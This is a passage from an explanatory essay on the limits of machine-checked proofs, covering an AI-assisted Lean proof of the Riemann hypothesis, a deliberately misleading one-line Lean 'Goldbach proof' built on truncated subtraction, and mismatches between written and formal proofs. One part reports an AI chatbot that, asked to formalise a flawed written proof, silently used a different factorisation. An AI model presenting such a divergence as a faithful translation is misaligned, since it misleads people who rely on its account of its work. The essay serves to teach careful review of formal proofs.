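On the day Alpöge released the code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same hypothesis without AI. EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that Masullo had worked on it for 12 years and that Vakil had planned another year of editing and review. Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft. Number 10 quotes the Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad, who had spent months reviewing the manuscript, as saying that it is "undergoing major revision". Until Masullo finishes the revision and experts can judge the method, the draft doesn't provide independent confirmation.

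Human-readable versions of Alpöge's proof are also incomplete. Rubinstein used AI systems to help write a 265-page guide, which reduces the hypothesis to thirteen unproved statements and identifies what it takes from the Lean code. On December 2, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that builds on Rubinstein's guide and a simplification by Sernau, but it still needs one estimate that Holtz does not derive. These papers show mathematicians where the difficult part is, but for now only the Lean proof establishes the theorem. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

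Five days after the release, the Czech site Root.cz reported a version of the Lean proof with 76,000 lines instead of 17.4 million (miho, in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*). More people can compile a proof of that size, and it has far fewer places to hide a malicious metaprogram.

An earlier result shows how people can eventually stop depending on the original code. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a particularly troublesome kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, don't exist. Quanta Magazine reports that within weeks mathematicians had posted a series of simpler proofs, including a three-page proof by the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another, asks an AI model for the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details without it. A reader who can follow the three-page proof can check it without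 trusting Lean's kernel, although readers can make mistakes too.

### A false Goldbach proof that fools no kernel

The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In December, *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) described a deliberately misleading Lean version for even numbers from 6 upwards. The proof relies on how Lean subtracts natural numbers and needs no kernel bug, new axiom or `sorry`. Because natural numbers can't be negative, Lean gives 0 whenever the true answer would be below zero, so 6 − 20 = 0.

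To say that p + q equals n, one might write that their difference is zero. In Lean, that version looks roughly like this:

```
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : Nat) (h : 6 ≤ n) (even : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q : Nat, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The last condition holds whenever p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every n in the theorem, and the proof fits on one line. For n = 20, the pair adds up to 6, not 20. Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers and found that it gave the right sum only for 6.

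All six kernel checks at comparator.live accepted the proof, correctly, since the formal theorem is true. The only false claim is that this theorem expresses the Goldbach conjecture. This is a statement mismatch, meaning that a formal statement differs in meaning from the informal theorem it is supposed to express.

No kernel can catch a statement mismatch, because the English claim isn't part of its input. Suppose one person submits this file as a proof of Goldbach, and another submits it as a proof that two odd primes have a sum of at most n. Only the first person has made a mistake, but the kernel receives the same file from both and has to return the same result.

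Checking the proof with more kernels or a verified checker therefore doesn't help. Comparator couldn't help in this experiment either, because the challenge itself had the wrong meaning.

This limits how convincing acceptance can be in the Bayesian example. Suppose the kernel is perfect, but for 1 in 1,000 false claims, someone writes a formal statement that has an easy proof and gets it accepted. Acceptance then multiplies the odds by only 100, since true claims are still accepted 10% of the time. The chance that the shocking claim is true rises to just 1%. Reading the statement carefully then helps more than running another checker.

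The Goldbach mismatch is easy to find. An experienced Lean user would be wary of the subtraction, and anyone can test the proof's answer at n = 20. A one-line proof of a famous open problem also strongly suggests that the statement is wrong. Karazoupis doesn't claim to have discovered the problem, and the experiment doesn't show how often such errors survive review.

Mismatches also happen without anyone trying to mislead. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland reports using Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but the site found that 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Two of the files also failed to compile in the newest version of Lean. The site has since corrected all these problems.

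### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof can differ from the written proof even when the formal statement is exactly right. Bastounis and colleagues give an example using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an AI chatbot a written proof based on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot produced a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

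They found less obvious differences between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four additional derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it proves something weaker. Another estimate, involving pressure, has a different bound and a different argument in Lean.

These differences don't cast doubt on OpenAI's final theorem. The functions in the derivative estimate have derivatives of every order, so requiring a fifth is harmless if the rest of the proof allows for it, and Lean checked that it does. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. They object to treating the Lean check as a substitute for reviewing the paper. They are right, because the Lean code they cite doesn't prove the four-derivative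 estimate, which another mathematician might rely on.

They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language can be arbitrarily difficult. No program can therefore do it for every possible text, but a number theorist can still read one formal statement and decide whether it matches the paper's claim. For a long paper, someone has to make that judgement for the main theorem and for every lemma that readers might want to use.
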